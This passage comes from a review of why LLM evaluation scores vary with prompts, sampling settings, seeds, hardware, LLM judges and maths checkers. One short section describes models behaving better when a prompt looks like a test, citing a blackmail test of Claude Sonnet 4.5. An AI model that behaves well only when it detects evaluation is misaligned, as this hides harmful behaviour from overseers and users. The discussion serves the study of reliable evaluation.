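The MATH row supports the argument well, because the automatic marking there recognised equivalent expressions, such as 0.5 and 1/2, and its rankings were as stable as the judge's. For the three multiple-choice tests at the top, however, the two methods differed in more than strictness. The automatic method compared the probabilities the model assigned to the options, while the judge read the model's written answer. The improvement may therefore also come from letting the model answer in its own words.

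Some sensitivity remained. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the judge's rankings of the same four models correlated at only 0.50. The correlation rose to 0.90 when Hua and colleagues added three commercial models, but models that differ widely in ability are easier to rank consistently.

A model's average score can also stay stable while its results on individual questions change. People marked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 prompts. The model was consistently right or consistently wrong on only 52% of the GPQA Diamond questions, compared with 86% for ARC-Challenge. Greedy decoding had removed the randomness of sampling, so the prompts seem to have changed which questions the model got right, even though its total score barely changed.

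The results are weak evidence about newer models on harder tests, because these models date from 2024 and early 2025 and several scored above 90% on ARC-Challenge, which leaves little room for variation. The results also cover only instruction-tuned models. The base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B showed a 19-point difference between prompts, and stricter or looser marking can't explain most of it.

### Averaging over prompts

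An evaluator who can't identify one fair prompt can average the score over $M$ prompts and report the spread as well:

$$\bar S=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}S(w_j)$$

If the prompts are a random sample of reasonable wordings and their scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the average over $M$ prompts has a standard error of about $\sigma/\sqrt{M}$ from the choice of prompts. With Gemma 2's standard deviation of 28 points, averaging over twelve prompts would leave an error of about 8 points. Reducing it to half a point would take more than 3,000 prompts, whereas one prompt was enough with the judge. Averaging also wouldn't correct the automatic method's tendency to give scores that are too low, so it is worth fixing the marking first.

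The number of answers required grows in proportion to the number of prompts. Twelve versions of MATH-500 require 6,000 answers instead of 500, and sampling 16 answers to each question in every version would require 96,000. On two benchmarks, *ProSA* (2024) tested only three prompt variants because of the price of OpenAI's models. But large numbers of prompts may be unnecessary. Hua and colleagues got closely matching results on ARC-Challenge from 12 prompts and from more than 100. Assigning one of the prompts to each question at random requires only as many answers as a single run. This estimates the same average but measures each prompt's performance less precisely.

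A company that will use one carefully written prompt needs the score for that prompt rather than an average across prompts. An average can also mislead in a before-and-after comparison if most of the prompts suit only the trained model, so it helps to report each version's score with its best standard prompt too.

### Prompts that look like tests

Safety evaluations can also underestimate harmful behavior, because a model may behave better when a prompt looks like a test. Suppose a model takes a harmful action in 1% of the scenarios that it treats as tests and in 10% of the others. If it treats 80% of a benchmark's scenarios as tests, its measured rate is 2.8%, although in ordinary use the rate could be close to 10%. An update that raised that share to 95% would cut the measured rate to about 1.5% without making the model any safer for users.

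Kutasov and colleagues found a gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5's behaviour in the blackmail test and its behaviour elsewhere, which would fit this pattern. The gap could equally come from the model's training on similar dilemmas, even if the model did not recognise the test. Running the same scenarios with and without signs of a test, such as an implausibly convenient opportunity to misbehave, would help distinguish the two explanations.

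## Repeat evaluations with different decoding settings, random seeds and software

Even with a fixed prompt, a score depends on how the software picks tokens, the maximum answer length and the random seed. Developers of reasoning models have chosen very different settings for AIME 2024, which has 30 questions. DeepSeek averaged scores over 64 answers per question, sampled at temperature 0.6 and limited to 32,768 tokens each. Oat-Zero's developers generated one greedy answer per question, with a limit of 3,000 tokens.

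To measure how much such choices matter, Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters and changed one setting at a time. Their standard settings were temperature 0.8, top-p 0.9 and a limit of 32,768 tokens. Except in the seed and software tests, they generally averaged results over ten seeds on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, another competition test, which has 40 questions.

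| What changed | Values tried | Largest difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 20 | about 15 points |
| Temperature | 0 to 1 | 15 points |
| Top-p | 0 to 1 | 8 points |
| Computing cluster | 5 | 8 points |
| Evaluation software | 2 | 4.5 points |

The paper reports a standard deviation across seeds of 5 to 15 points, but 15 must be the gap between the best and worst runs. Independent answers to 30 questions can't give a standard deviation above $\sqrt{0.25/30}$, or 9.1 points. The best and worst of 20 runs typically lie 3.7 standard deviations apart, so a 15-point gap suggests a standard deviation of about 4 points.

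The gap also grows with the number of runs. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, ran one model 64 times on AIME 2024, and its best and worst scores differed by more than 20 points. They attribute the instability to questions that a model answers correctly between 20% and 80% of the time. Such questions are especially common in AIME 2024.

Seed noise also inflates the other rows of the table. If single runs have a standard deviation of 4.8 points, an average over ten seeds has a standard error of 1.5 points. The highest and lowest of eleven such averages would typically differ by about 5 points even if temperature had no effect. The 15-point temperature effect is much larger than that. The 8-point top-p effect is less certain because it is the largest among nine models. The general rise in scores with top-p is better evidence of a real effect than that 8-point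 gap.

The same caution applies to comparing the computing clusters, where noise alone would typically produce a gap of 3 or 4 points. If different hardware only rounds numbers differently, moving to another cluster is much like changing the seed, and the gap should shrink with more runs.

Hochlehnert and colleagues compared two evaluation programs, lighteval and evalchemy, using three seeds with each. On AIME 2024, one model scored 26.6% with both programs, but s1.1-7B scored 22.2% with one and 17.7% with the other. This 4.5-point gap is larger than the 1 to 2 points they say software differences generally cause, but it is only about 1.7 standard errors.

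### How a length limit can create a gain

A limit on answer length affects models differently, because some need more tokens to reach an answer. Mu and colleagues trained two of DeepSeek's distilled models with RL, cutting off training answers at 8,192 tokens. They then tested the models on AIME 2024 with two length limits.

| Model | 32,768 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, before RL | 28.8% | 19.2% |
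| 1.5B, after RL | 36.4% | 32.0% |
| **Gain** | **7.6 points** | **12.8 points** |
| 7B, before RL | 55.3% | 39.3% |
| 7B, after RL | 54.4% | 51.7% |
| **Gain** | **−0.9 points** | **12.4 points** |

The 7B model seems to have gained 12 points from training with the shorter limit, but it gained nothing with the longer one. Training probably taught it to finish sooner, which is useful to someone who pays by the token, but not to solve more problems.

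Hochlehnert and colleagues found that longer answers were more often wrong, even when the model finished them well within the length limit.

### Which published gains survived a re-test

Hochlehnert and colleagues then re-tested published models using the same software and type of GPU. They gave each model a suitable chat template and its own best decoding settings, and ran the AIME and AMC tests with ten seeds each. The table covers five models that other groups had trained with RL, starting from DeepSeek's R1-Distill-1.5B. Scores are averages, with the standard deviation across seeds in brackets.

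| Model | AIME 2024 | Gain in standard errors | AIME 2025 | Gain in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.7 (4.8) | – | 22.3 (5.2) | – |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 (7.7) | 0.9 | 22.7 (5.6) | 0.2 |
| II-Thought | 32.0 (5.9) | 1.4 | 24.0 (4.1) | 0.8 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 (5.5) | 2.6 | 24.0 (6.4) | 0.7 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 (4.3) | 3.7 | 27.0 (3.7) | 2.3 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 (6.6) | 3.2 | 30.3 (4.3) | 3.7 |

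The standard error of the difference between two ten-seed averages is $\sqrt{(s_0^2+s_1^2)/10}$, where $s_0$ and $s_1$ are the standard deviations across seeds. For Open-RS2 on AIME 2024, the standard error is 2.9 points, so its gain of 2.6 points could easily be noise. DeepScaleR's gain of 8.3 points is more than three times its standard error of 2.6 points.

In one chart, Hochlehnert and colleagues compare the published gains with how much the starting model's score varies between single runs, and suggest that none of the methods significantly beats the starting model. This test is too strict for averages, which vary much less than single runs. Their table supports a real gain for DeepScaleR, as they acknowledge elsewhere. FastCuRL's gain on AIME 2024 is just as clear, but less of it carried over to the 2025 exam.

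Other models showed the same weakness more strongly. After RL training from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LIMR's score rose from 20.7% to 30.7% on AIME 2024 but fell from 8.7% to 7.8% on AIME 2025. This pattern would fit the earlier evidence that Qwen2.5 had seen some older test questions. OpenThinker, trained with SFT from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gained about 18 points on each exam. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that SFT generalises better than RL, but OpenThinker was trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, so the advantage may come from having a strong teacher model.

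### More seeds don't replace more questions

These standard errors cover only the randomness in the models' answers, which extra seeds reduce. They leave out the data noise described earlier, which comes from having only 30 questions and doesn't shrink as seeds are added.

The average and standard deviation are enough to estimate this data noise. The starting model gets 28.7% of answers right, so the variance of a single mark is $0.287\times0.713=0.205$. The standard deviation between runs is 4.8 points, so sampling accounts for $30\times0.048^2=0.069$ of this variance. The remaining 0.136 comes from differences in difficulty between questions. With ten seeds, the standard error of the model's score is 1.5 points from sampling and $\sqrt{0.136/30}$, or 6.7 points, from the choice of questions.

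Comparing two models on the same questions removes some of this uncertainty, because both tend to find the same questions hard. If their success rates across questions had a correlation of 0.9, the choice of questions would add about 2.9 points of standard error to DeepScaleR's gain. Including sampling noise, the total would be 3.9 points, and the gain would fall from 3.2 standard errors to 2.1. With a correlation of 0.8, the gain would be 1.7 standard errors. The similar gain on AIME 2025 is therefore stronger evidence than extra runs of the 2024 exam would be.

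The same arithmetic can help an evaluator decide how to allocate a fixed number of answers. Ten answers to each of 30 questions would give the starting model's score a standard error of about 6.9 points. One answer to each of 300 similar questions would reduce it to 2.6 points.

### One temperature for all models, or the best for each

Even when an evaluator tests a model at the same temperature before and after training, the size of the gain can depend on which temperature they pick. In the fireworks problem, the model gives the right token, "70", a probability of 0.6. Suppose training raises this to 0.9 and lowers "84" and "14" to 0.08 and 0.02. Accuracy then rises by 30 points at temperature 1, about 21 at temperature 0.5 and zero at temperature 0, where both versions always answer correctly. Without the training, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 would raise accuracy by 40 points,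 more than the training adds at temperature 1.

Using the same decoding settings for every model can also put some models at an unfair disadvantage. DeepSeek recommends temperatures of 0.5 to 0.7 for R1 to prevent endless repetition, so testing R1 at temperature 0 would penalise it for a problem users can avoid. Hochlehnert and colleagues therefore advise tuning temperature and top-p for each model, then keeping them fixed across tasks.

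The case for a shared temperature is that tuning gives developers another way to raise a score. If an evaluator tries eleven temperatures on AIME 2024, with ten seeds each, and the standard deviation between runs is 4.8 points, the best average score will be about 2.4 points too high on average even if temperature makes no difference. With Open-RS2's standard deviation of 7.7 points, it would be about 3.9 points too high, so tuning favours models whose scores vary more between runs. A shared setting also takes less compute and makes it easier to see what changed between two versions.

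Choosing each model's temperature on separate questions avoids most of this bias. This is probably better for someone choosing between models, if they will use the tuned settings. For judging an update, it helps to report the shared-temperature result too, because if a gain appears only there, users could perhaps have got it by changing the old model's temperature, without the training.

The best temperature may also depend on the prompt. In *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models*, Salah and Muneer (2026) tested Grok 4.1 on 39 olympiad-level maths problems, comparing a plain prompt with one that added "Solve this step by step". They let the model reason before answering with both prompts.

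| Temperature | Plain prompt | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 of 39 | 21 of 39 |
| 0.4 | 23 of 39 | 21 of 39 |
| 0.7 | 23 of 39 | 20 of 39 |
| 1 | 20 of 39 | 23 of 39 |

The plain prompt led at the middle temperatures and the step-by-step prompt led at temperature 1. Salah and Muneer suggest that the extra instruction interferes with the model's own reasoning at moderate temperatures and steadies it at high ones. The reversal is plausible but could easily be noise, because they took only one answer per problem in each condition and no lead exceeds three problems. Even if the prompts had differed on only those three problems, one prompt or the other would win all three by chance a quarter of the time.

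They also report that reasoning multiplied accuracy by 6.0 at temperature 0 and by 14.3 at temperature 1. Nearly all of this difference comes from the scores without reasoning, which fell from 7 correct answers out of 78 at temperature 0 to 3 at temperature 1. With reasoning, the model got 42 right at temperature 0 and 43 at temperature 1.

### Thirty runs of each system

Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonBENCH*, studied variation between runs across more kinds of task. They tested 12 models with a simple prompt, and ten reasoning strategies with one model, GPT-4.1 Nano. Some strategies prompt the model for a single answer, while others call it many times to search through partial solutions. The six tasks included code, science problems and sonnets, and the researchers ran most configurations 30 times.

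On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, the best strategy outscored its closest rival in 77% of paired runs, and the best model outscored its closest rival in 88%. If both strategies' scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, a 77% win rate means that their averages differ by about one standard deviation. Averaging ten runs of each strategy would then put the better one ahead about 99% of the time.

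How many runs an evaluator needs depends on the gap they want to detect. Potatmitis and colleagues planned for 5-point differences and found standard deviations of at least 4 points in 19 combinations of a task with a model or strategy. With a standard deviation of 4 points, detecting a 5-point difference nine times out of ten takes roughly 15 runs of each system. Their minimum of nine runs is for judging whether the variation is large enough to cause trouble, not for detecting such a difference.

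Repeating a test doesn't correct a systematic error. When Potatmitis and colleagues improved the prompts and the programs that read the answers, GPT-4.1 Nano's average with the simplest strategy rose from 11% to 31%, but its scores did not become noticeably more consistent from run to run. Thirty runs with the original set-up would have given a precise but misleadingly low average.

Lowering the temperature didn't make the scores more consistent either. They ran three strategies on three tasks at temperatures of 0, 0.35 and 0.7. In two of the nine combinations, the strategy always scored 0% or always scored 100%. In the other seven, the middle half of the scores was spread about as widely at temperature 0 as at 0.7, and sometimes more widely.

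This shows that variation can persist without random token choices, but the strategies could be the cause. All three involve several steps, and at least one randomly selects which partial solutions to continue. A small difference in an early step can also change the rest of the search. The test used only GPT-4.1 Nano, so it doesn't show how much a single direct answer from a newer model would vary.

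### Why temperature 0 is not fully repeatable

Even one direct answer can change at temperature 0, because computers round after each addition, which makes the order of the additions matter. If a computer keeps three significant figures, adding 0.004 to 1.00 twice gives 1.00, since each sum rounds down. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.01. Models add up long lists of numbers this way for every token.

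The order of the additions can depend on other users' requests. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), written by the developers of SGLang, a program for running models, explains that a server processes a prompt in a batch with these requests. The size of the batch affects how the software splits up the sums, so the same prompt can produce slightly different numbers at busy and quiet times. *LLM-42* (2026) describes how these differences then spread through the model's layers and from one token to the next.

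This usually has no visible effect, because the most likely token is far ahead. But *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) explains that when the top two tokens are almost tied, a difference in the last digit can change which one is chosen. The model then continues from a different token, and a long chain of reasoning has many points where this can happen.

A common explanation is that parallel processors finish their work in an unpredictable order. The company Thinking Machines Lab disputed this in a 2025 post, quoted by Willison (2025), arguing that the calculation seldom depends on which processor finishes first and that varying server load is the main cause. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) notes that a model can give identical results every time it processes the same batch, but different results when the same prompt arrives in another batch. Fixing the random seed doesn't prevent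 this variation.

Lower numerical precision also produces larger differences, because it rounds more coarsely. According to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), Yuan and others found in 2025 that reasoning models' accuracy under greedy decoding changed with numerical precision, batch size, and the number and type of GPUs.

Developers can stop batch size from affecting a model's output by making the software add numbers in the same order every time. Thinking Machines Lab got identical output from 1,000 repeated runs this way. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the slowdown from this method at about 61.5% and says that SGLang's developers reduced it to about 34%. *LLM-42* proposes keeping the fast calculation and, only for requests that need repeatable answers, checking the tokens afterwards and redoing any that fail.

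Greedy decoding makes a score repeatable, but the score can still be a poor estimate because it hides how much the model's answers vary when sampled. Mu and colleagues found that when a model answers a question correctly in only some samples, one more training step could change whether its greedy answer is correct. They recommend averaging several sampled runs on a large benchmark instead.

### Requiring a right answer every time

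Averaging repeated runs gives a good estimate of accuracy but doesn't show how often a model's answers change. A model that always gets the same 90% of questions right and the rest wrong scores 90% on single tries, and still scores 90% if it must answer a question correctly four times in a row. A model with a 90% chance of getting any question right on each try also scores about 90% on single tries, but only about 66% when all four must be right.

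*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built around this difference. Its 544 prompts set tasks that are easy for most people, such as counting how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in groups of four closely related versions, so researchers can check whether a model can handle small changes as well as repeated tries.

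Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models, and the best five scored 96% to 98% on single tries. When the researchers required consistent success across repeated tries and related prompts, those five averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. Given several tries, the same models solved every group at least once, so they had the necessary abilities but didn't use them consistently. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across the models.

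Small error rates add up quickly under such a rule. A model with an independent 97% chance of being right on each try will be right four times in a row only 89% of the time, so the drop to 85.8% doesn't require an unusual weakness. The drop still matters to a business that runs the same task thousands of times without checking the results.

The test probably overstates how often models fail on easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, then built the groups from those questions. This suits their aim of finding unreliable behaviour, but it excludes starting questions that all five models got right on every try.

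Another recent benchmark shows how much consistency differs between current models. *EarthRecord* (2026) gave models 226 questions about changes in satellite images, three times each. Claude Opus 5.5 got 13 questions right only once or twice out of three, compared with 100 for GPT-6 Luna. GPT-6 Luna got about 40% of individual answers right, against 31% for Qwen 3.7 Flash, but Qwen answered slightly more questions correctly all three times (44, against 42 for GPT-6 Luna).

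Post-training can improve this kind of reliability even while reducing variety. In the earlier two-problem example, training lowered the average chance of at least one success in 16 tries but raised the average chance of four successes in four tries from about 6% to 41%.

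## The same answers scored by different evaluators

A model's score can also change when a different judge or grading program scores the same answers. Experiments that vary only the evaluator show how much the choice of evaluator matters.

### Turning verdicts into scores

When an evaluator compares answers in pairs, researchers usually turn the verdicts into scores with the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each language model an ability $\theta$ and assumes that the evaluator prefers model A's answer to model B's with probability

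$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma(\theta_A-\theta_B)$$

Fitting the model means finding the abilities that make the observed verdicts most likely. If A and B have equal ability, A has a 50% chance of winning. If A's ability is higher by 1, the chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, the chance is 88%. So if A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A should beat C 88% of the time. Real verdicts may not follow this pattern, and if A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, no set of abilities fits all three results. The method also works for human votes, such as those on Chatbot Arena.

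Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, add terms for influences other than quality:

$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma\big(\theta_A-\theta_B+\gamma+\beta z+\lambda_A-\lambda_B\big)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the advantage of appearing first, $z$ is how much longer A's answer is, in standard deviations, and $\beta$ is the effect of that difference in length. The $\lambda$ terms are the judge's bias towards each model, which matters most for models from the judge's own family. The estimates below come from fitting the model to GPT-4's verdicts on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions. The last column converts each estimate into a model's win rate against an equally capable one.

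| Influence | Estimate | Win rate against an equal |
|---|---|---|
| Same family as the judge | 0.411 | 60% |
| Answer one standard deviation longer | 0.163 | 54% |
| Answer appears first | −0.165 | 46% |

The estimates are in log-odds, so 0.411 raises a 50% win rate to 60%, but a 90% win rate only to 93%. If both models belong to the judge's family, the two terms cancel.

The same-family figure is uncertain, and the paper gives no interval for it. If all the verdicts come from GPT-4, pairwise comparisons can't separate an OpenAI model's ability from GPT-4's favouritism, because the formula always adds the two together. Katoch and colleagues also use GPT-4's scores for single answers, but these help only if GPT-4 is impartial when it gives them. They report that the correction raised the estimates for models from the judge's provider, whereas removing favouritism should lower them. The reported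 interval for answer order is −0.253 to +0.076, which includes zero. The upper end is probably missing a minus sign, because an interval of −0.253 to −0.076 would be symmetrical around the estimate.

Collecting more verdicts of the same kind would not remove such biases. In these data, Claude v1's answers appeared second far more often than first, and LLaMA-13B's appeared first far more often than second, so any preference for one position helped one model and hurt the other. The corrected and uncorrected rankings had a Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.80, so they ordered about one in ten pairs of models differently.

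### Five models and five judges

In *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), five models answered the MT-Bench questions, and each then scored all the answers from 1 to 10. Each column below gives one judge's average scores, based on one answer per question, with the highest in bold.

| Model | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
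| Gemini 3 Flash | **8.02** | 8.98 | 8.20 | **9.88** | **8.68** |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.91 | 8.81 | **8.67** | 9.71 | 8.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.96 | **9.06** | 7.91 | 9.62 | 8.52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.87 | 8.71 | 6.90 | 8.58 | 7.26 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | **8.02** | 8.39 | 6.09 | 7.16 | 5.99 |

Gemini, GPT and Claude each rank first under at least one judge. Qwen has the lowest average across the five judges but ties for first when it is the judge. If the judges differed only in overall strictness, they would all rank the models in the same order. But the Claude judge scores Gemini 2.7 points above Qwen, while the Qwen judge scores them equally.

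Much of the judges' disagreement about the top ranks involves models that are nearly tied. Averaged over the five judges, Gemini scores 8.75, GPT 8.72 and Claude 8.61. But GPT-5.2 leads by almost half a point when it is the judge, and noise is unlikely to explain that lead because the 95% margins on those scores are about 0.12.

Rankings were steadier on MindEval, which simulates mental health support sessions and scores them on specific criteria from 1 to 5. Four of the five judges put the models in the same order, with Claude first and GPT second. But Claude's lead over GPT ranged from 0.16 points with the Llama judge to 1.45 with the Claude judge, so agreement on the order doesn't establish how much better one model is.

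### Fifteen expected results

Unlike *CyclicJudge*, *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) started with outside expectations of which model should win. It listed 15 expected results, such as Claude Opus 4.5 beating Opus 4.1, and checked whether they held on MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2 or Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user prompts. Ayyagari generated the ten candidate models' answers once, then had each judge score them ten times at temperature 0. The main judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the others were Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 4.6 did not finish AlpacaEval.

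Twelve of the 15 results held in every run of the main judge, but only eight held in every run of every judge that evaluated them.

| Outcome | Results |
|---|---|
| Held in every run of every judge | 8 |
| Judges disagreed about the winner | 3 |
| A judge's winner changed between runs | 2 |
| Every judge preferred the other model | 2 |

The fall from 12 to eight is partly due to the strict rule, since more runs give a result more chances to fail. One of the four extra failures came from a single run out of ten. In the other three, at least one judge usually picked the opposite winner. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, was the only judge that ranked itself above Qwen3-235B on Arena-Hard, and all three Claude judges reversed the order.

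The apparent favouritism may have another cause, because a length limit cut off about 13% of the Arena-Hard answers and the judges may have penalised this differently. The candidate's answer also always appeared second, so a preference for one position would not average out. Ayyagari chose the 15 results himself, mostly from companies' product tiers, model generations and public rankings, so eight out of 15 is not a replication rate for published research. A failure also does not show that the judge was wrong, because the expectation may have been wrong instead.

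Absolute scores depended on the judge even more. The same answers averaged 7.64 on MT-Bench when Sonnet 4.6 judged them and 9.58 when Gemini 2.5 Pro did, so scores from two studies are not comparable unless both studies used the same judge.

### Asking the same judge again

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, judge pairs of answers to 29 questions, with each model repeating each comparison 50 times at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict for that question. About a third of the questions showed no such variation, while for 28%, more than a fifth of the verdicts differed.

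The study's design makes judges look less reliable than they usually are. Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality, which averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 when scored separately, so some of these pairs may have had no correct winner. He also shuffled the order of the answers between trials, so a judge that always chose the first answer would appear to change its verdict about half the time. In separate tests at temperature 0, the rate of changed verdicts fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. Rewording the judge's instructions changed the most common verdict in five of 20 cases.

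Changed verdicts mostly cancel out in a win rate. If 13.6% of verdicts differ from the usual one, the resulting standard deviation of a win rate over 100 questions is at most about 3.4 points. Ayyagari found the same thing on larger benchmarks. Two runs of the main judge disagreed on about 5% of comparisons, yet the sets of top one, top three and top five models never changed. (He counts disagreements between pairs of runs, which gives higher figures than Yagubyan's measure. If one verdict in ten is unusual, 18% of pairs disagree.)

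The other judges differed widely in how often their verdicts changed between runs. Only 0.13% of Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts changed on Arena-Hard, while 9.7% of Sonnet 4.5's changed on AlpacaEval. Sonnet's top three on Arena-Hard also changed in at least half of the pairs of runs. Some of Haiku's consistency could come from the server returning stored replies, which the experiment did not prevent.

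Repeating the judging does not reduce data noise, which comes from the choice of prompts. On Arena-Hard, the main judge could not reliably separate six of the nine neighbouring pairs in its ranking, and the number was still six when the judge's randomness was removed from the calculation.

### A steady judge can be steadily wrong

A judge that always preferred the first answer would give identical verdicts if the order stayed fixed, but those verdicts wouldn't measure quality. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found milder cases of this among 21 judges. Qwen 3 8B had a repeatability score of 0.992, where 1 is perfect. But when each pair appeared in both orders, it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time. On JudgeBench, whose pairs have an objectively correct winner, its agreement with the answer key was only 0.29 on Cohen's $\kappa$.

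Cohen's $\kappa$ corrects agreement for chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often the judge matches the reference verdicts, and $p_e$ is how often it would match them by chance. A value of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. On MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people 85% of the time but had a $\kappa$ of only 0.51. Chance agreement, which Norman and colleagues give as the reason for the gap, can't explain all of it. With three equally common verdicts (A, B or tie), chance agreement is one third, and 85% agreement would give a $\kappa$ of 0.77. The 85% excludes comparisons that people called a tie, so the judge's poor performance on ties probably explains much of the rest.

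### Whether stronger judges solve the problem

Stronger judges are better at recognising correct answers. On JudgeBench, $\kappa$ rose from 0.31 for GPT-4o to 0.61 for GPT-5.4, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.88. The improvement did not extend to every kind of error, as GPT-5.4 favoured one answer position more strongly than GPT-4o did. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth among the 21 judges on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench. Norman and colleagues switched off built-in reasoning in the models that had it, so those models may judge better in normal use.

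*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compares larger Qwen3 judges with smaller ones, and newer judges from the company MiniMax with older ones, on four sets of judgements. Going from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters raised Qwen3's accuracy from 46% to 62% on LLMBar, where the worse answer is superficially attractive. Further increases in size helped less, and on PandaLM, a more general set, the 32-billion-parameter model was no better than the smallest. None of the MiniMax updates gave a statistically significant gain.

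More accurate judges showed less position bias on LLMBar. The smallest Qwen3 model changed 32% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places. MiniMax-M2.7, the most accurate judge on PandaLM, still changed 14.7%.

### What judges reward

Judges can agree with each other, or with voters, and still reward the wrong things. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) asked judges to rate answers from several models on five criteria and to give an overall verdict. Across the models, the overall score correlated at 0.999 with style, 0.88 with correctness and 0.11 with conciseness.

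They then altered the answers of the model with the highest score and had GPT-4o mini judge them again.

| Change to every answer | Fall in score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Heavily shortened | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

The judge penalised sarcasm far more than a factual error. Sarcasm was the larger change, since it affects every sentence of an answer, while a wrong fact affects only one part. But a developer who tuned a model to this judge would still have had much more reason to work on its tone than on its accuracy.

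Formatting still influences newer judges. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with formatting such as headings and bullets. On 30 pairs, four of the judges chose the formatted version between 73% and 97% of the time, compared with 57% for two human annotators. The fifth, GPT-4o, chose it 53% of the time. Two annotators are too few to establish what people generally prefer, but the gap for the most biased judges is large.

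*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reduced the influence of style by taking all the answers to each instruction from a single model. For 842 instructions, people or programs marked whether each answer met each constraint. One answer counted as better than another only if it met every constraint the other met, plus at least one more. Models acting as judges then ranked the answers. The best judge, Gemini 3 Pro, had a Kendall correlation of 0.61 with the correct order, compared with 0.76 for people. GPT-5.1 reached 0.53, and no specialised reward model exceeded 0.2.

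Judges were weakest at noticing broken constraints. The table gives their F1 scores, the measure R-Judge also uses, for identifying both met and broken constraints.

| Judge | Constraints met | Constraints broken |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.85 | 0.34 |

The answers met about 75% of the constraints, so a judge that always replied "met" would score about 0.85 in the first column and 0 in the second. Qwen 3 32B's 0.85 is therefore not evidence that it judges well. Judges were also less accurate on subjective constraints, such as a requested style. They did worse when the answers were better, so they will tend to be least reliable when comparing good models. Checking constraints one at a time worked better than asking which answer was better overall.

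### Programs that reject correct answers

A marking program does not judge style, but it can reject correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used maths checkers on answers to questions from four training sets. GPT-4o supplied the reference verdicts, which closely matched human judgements in a sample of 1,000. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but the checkers rejected an average of 14% of correct answers, and about 22% on the hardest set.

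Most of the mistakes concern the form of the answer. A checker may reject "180 minutes" when the reference answer is "3 hours". In *TinyV* (2025), one pair of equivalent answers differs only in whether infinity has a plus sign. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes a checker that rejected 0.028672 as the answer to a probability problem, although it is exactly equal to the reference answer, 448/15625.

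That paper also used two evaluators to mark the same 500 answers to MATH-500, and their scores were nearly 28 points apart. The rule-based checker rejected 52 correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so its score was 10.4 points too low. An LLM checker rejected 81 correct answers and accepted 168 wrong ones, so its score was 17.4 points too high.

If a checker never accepts a wrong answer, the measured score is the true accuracy multiplied by the share of correct answers that the checker recognises. Suppose a model is right half the time both before and after an update that teaches it the expected format. If the share recognised rises from 86% to 98%, the measured score rises from 43% to 49%, even though the model is no better at maths. By contrast, one of the checkers recognised about 92% of the correct answers from two strong reasoning models, a smaller share than for weaker models,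 so it would understate the stronger models' lead.

*Checking the Checkers* cites an audit of 226,000 answers that a checker had rejected, of which 38.5% were correct. The same checker could also accept wrong answers, because it allowed any answer within one of the correct number if that number was 10,000 or more. The choice of checker therefore matters. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes dropping two checkers, including the one built for DeepScaleR, because they made more errors of both kinds.

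### Correcting for order and length

The simplest remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders. Soumik kept a verdict if it was the same in both orders and otherwise called a tie. This raised agreement with people by 0.7 to 4.7 points on MT-Bench, depending on the judge, but lowered it by 1.5 to 11 points on LLMBar.

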